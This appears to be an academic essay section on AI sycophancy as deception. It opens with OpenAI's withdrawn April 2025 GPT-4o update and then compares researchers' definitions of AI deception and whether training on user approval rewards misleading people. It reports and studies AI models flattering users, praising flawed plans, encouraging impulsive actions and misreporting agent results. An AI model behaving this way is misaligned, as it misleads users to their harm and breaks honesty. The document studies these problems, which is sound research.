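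On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The case therefore does not show that the ratings alone caused the problem.

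Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. The small number of users who tried OpenAI's update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

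That statement treats approval as evidence of what is good for users. If approval were itself the users' payoff, the company would have had little to interpret. However, user feedback also contributed to the decision to withdraw the update a few days later. People may like individual answers and still object to a model's behavior once they have seen more of it.

### Payoff clauses in definitions of AI deception

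Researchers who define deception for AI systems disagree about payoffs much as philosophers and biologists do. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, put the receiver's loss at the center. On their definition, a speaker is deceptive if the listener gets a lower expected reward than he would have got by acting on his prior beliefs. If the speaker raises the listener's reward, she is altruistic. This is a receiver-harm condition with a no-signal baseline, and the definition does not require the speaker to gain. (The printed formula subtracts the two rewards in the wrong order, so that helpful speakers would count as deceptive, but the text is clear.)

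Their measure averages over what the speaker might say in a given state. In the plan review, a user with a flawed plan gets 0 half the time and 8 the other half, for an average of 4. He would get 8 without a review, so the model is deceptive about flawed plans. A user with a sound plan gets 10 with the review and 5 without it, so the same model is altruistic about sound plans.

Abdulhai and colleagues allow the listener's reward to include the accuracy of his beliefs as well as his success in the task. To see which mattered more, they asked 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was in conversations about buying a house, nutrition and small talk between colleagues. In the housing conversations, the ratings correlated at 0.34 with the listener's loss in the task and at 0.67 with his loss of accuracy. Combining the two measures raised the correlation only to 0.70. Accuracy also predicted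 the ratings better than task reward did in the other two settings. People's judgments of deception seem to depend more on what happens to the listener's beliefs than on what happens to his payoff.

A later paper with the same first author drops the payoff clause. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure "belief misalignment", which is how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs are after a conversation than before it. It correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of 60 dialogues, higher than any other measure they tested. One of those measures, "deceptive regret", correlated at 0.74, but in this paper the term means how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction, so the comparison doesn't test the 2024 payoff clause.

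Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a penalty in training. In a task where a model tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, their most effective method produced a misalignment score of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version of the model, but its task score was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. To apply this penalty, developers need to know the facts about the house but not what kind of house would suit the buyer, which is a practical advantage over a penalty for harm. The belief penalty is harder to use when someone asks whether they treated a friend badly, because there is often no agreed fact to compare their beliefs with.

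Francis Ward and others define deception using intention. In the version given in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe it. The definition sets no condition on anyone's payoff, and it identifies beliefs and intentions from behavior. T believes something if T acts as though he had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had he observed it to be false. Roughly, S intends an outcome if S would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

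Surprisingly, this definition may not count the model's praise in the plan review as deception. The user who goes ahead with a flawed plan has a false belief, because he would have revised the plan if he had known about the flaw. But a model that aims only for high ratings would praise the plan even if he were certain to go ahead anyway, because praise gets a 9. So it does not intend him to go ahead, and it does not deceive him into doing so. It does intend the rating, but if he would give the same 9 to praise that he knew to be false, the rating does not depend on a false belief either.

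Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid this problem by defining deception more loosely, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Pleasing the user is such an outcome, so a model that regularly praises flawed plans counts as deceptive whether or not anyone is worse off.

A survey also called *AI Deception*, by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), takes its definition from the study of animal signals. The receiver's act must benefit the sender, at least potentially, and be a rational response to a belief that differs from the sender's own. The definition does not require harm to the receiver. The survey lists sycophancy as a form of deception and gives continued use and positive evaluations as examples of a benefit to the model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise requires that misrepresenting information bring "some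 advantage".

Definitions used to test AI agents can be simpler. *AgentDecept* (2026) classifies an agent's report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, what the agent did or the result. A faithful report of a failed task is not deceptive.

| Definition | Must the sender gain? | Must the receiver lose? |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024 | No | Yes, compared with no signal |
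| Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025 | No | No, but his beliefs must become less accurate |
| Sahbane and colleagues | No, but it must intend to cause his decision | No |
| Park and colleagues | No, but the false beliefs must serve some other outcome | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Yes | No |
| *AgentDecept* | No | No |

Only the first of these definitions requires the receiver to lose something, so it is the only one under which misleading praise would no longer be deceptive if the user's rating were his payoff. Researchers who measure a victim's loss may also use a different baseline. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper about detecting deceptive opponents in games, compares what the victim gets with what he would have got if he could have seen through the bluff.

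### The case for approval and the case for interests

The best argument for using people's own preferences is that designers have no special authority over how users should live. A user may have reasons for a plan that the model doesn't know about, or may want encouragement for a first attempt and criticism later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the withdrawn update, noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". A model that criticizes a plan after the user has asked only for encouragement replaces the user's judgment with the designers'. The experiments on paternalistic lies also suggest that people resent others guessing what is good for them.

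This argument supports respecting requests more than maximizing ratings. Someone who asks a model to praise a plan regardless of its quality knows that the praise carries no information about that quality, so it does not mislead him. He can enjoy it and still revise the plan. The user in the example rates misleading praise highly but never agreed to it.

The user's rating is also a poor guide to harm because he gives it while he is still misled. A fraud victim who hasn't discovered the fraud may thank the person who committed it. If the victim's approval determined whether he was harmed, more convincing deceptions would count as less harmful.

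One could ask the user before the review which policy he wants the model to follow. If he cares only about the plan, he will choose honesty, which gives him 9 on average instead of 7 or 6.5. Judging his interests this way does not override his goals, because it uses his own payoffs and corrects only his information. The Federal Trade Commission's test treats consumers' preferences the same way.

Informed preferences and later welfare can conflict. A cook might know that a restaurant will probably lose money and want to open it anyway. A model that exaggerated the risks to stop her would be deceiving her paternalistically, even if she ended up better off. In that case, a definition that requires harm to the receiver would count the exaggeration as deception if it measured her payoff by what she would want if informed, but not if it measured her payoff by her later welfare.

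Nobody observes informed preferences directly, so developers have to estimate what users would want if they knew more, and they could mistake their own values for the users' values. They can reduce this risk by asking for ratings after users have seen the results of following the advice, or by letting users compare several kinds of answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes a study in which 500 people each talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model before choosing one to continue with. Such a choice is better informed than a rating of a single answer, although users still don't know which advice would have worked out best.

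### Does the training reward benefit the model?

A definition that requires the sender to benefit raises a different problem, because it is not obvious that anything benefits a language model. But the sender doesn't have to care about the benefit, just as a firefly doesn't have to care about her fitness. Fallis and Lewis want a benefit that explains why the sender misleads, and a training reward can provide that explanation because it makes high-scoring answers more common.

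Past training explains why a model flatters. In an ordinary conversation, a good rating does not immediately change the model, and it may never do so unless developers use it in later training. Read strictly, Skyrms's definition requires the sender to gain on each occasion, so it would exclude most flattery. Definitions based on a signal's function handle flattery more easily because they depend on what the training favored.

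The reward must also explain this particular behavior. A model might praise a flawed plan because it missed the flaw, or because it learned to praise from polite reviews in its training text. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a false output as strategic only if it becomes more likely as its benefit to the model increases, recurs in similar contexts and actually influences the receiver. One could test a model by presenting the same flawed plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model pointed out the flaw only in the stranger's plan, it could not have just missed the flaw in the user's.

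Even if the reward explains the praise, it may not explain why the model misleads. If users would rate praise 9 even knowing that the model praised everything, training would favor praise because it is pleasant, and the false beliefs would be a side effect. But if they would rate praise only 3, lower than criticism, once they knew it was empty, the high rating would depend on their being misled. The model would then benefit from misleading them in the sense Fallis and Lewis require.

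Cheng and colleagues expect people may like flattery less once they recognize it, as they would with an insincere friend, but leave this for future research. In their experiment on the stated author of a reply, they told participants whether the adviser was an AI but not whether it was a flatterer, so the results do not settle the question. Researchers could run a similar experiment and tell half the participants that the model endorses almost everyone. If those participants gave much lower ratings, this would be evidence that training on approval rewards models for misleading people and not just for being pleasant.
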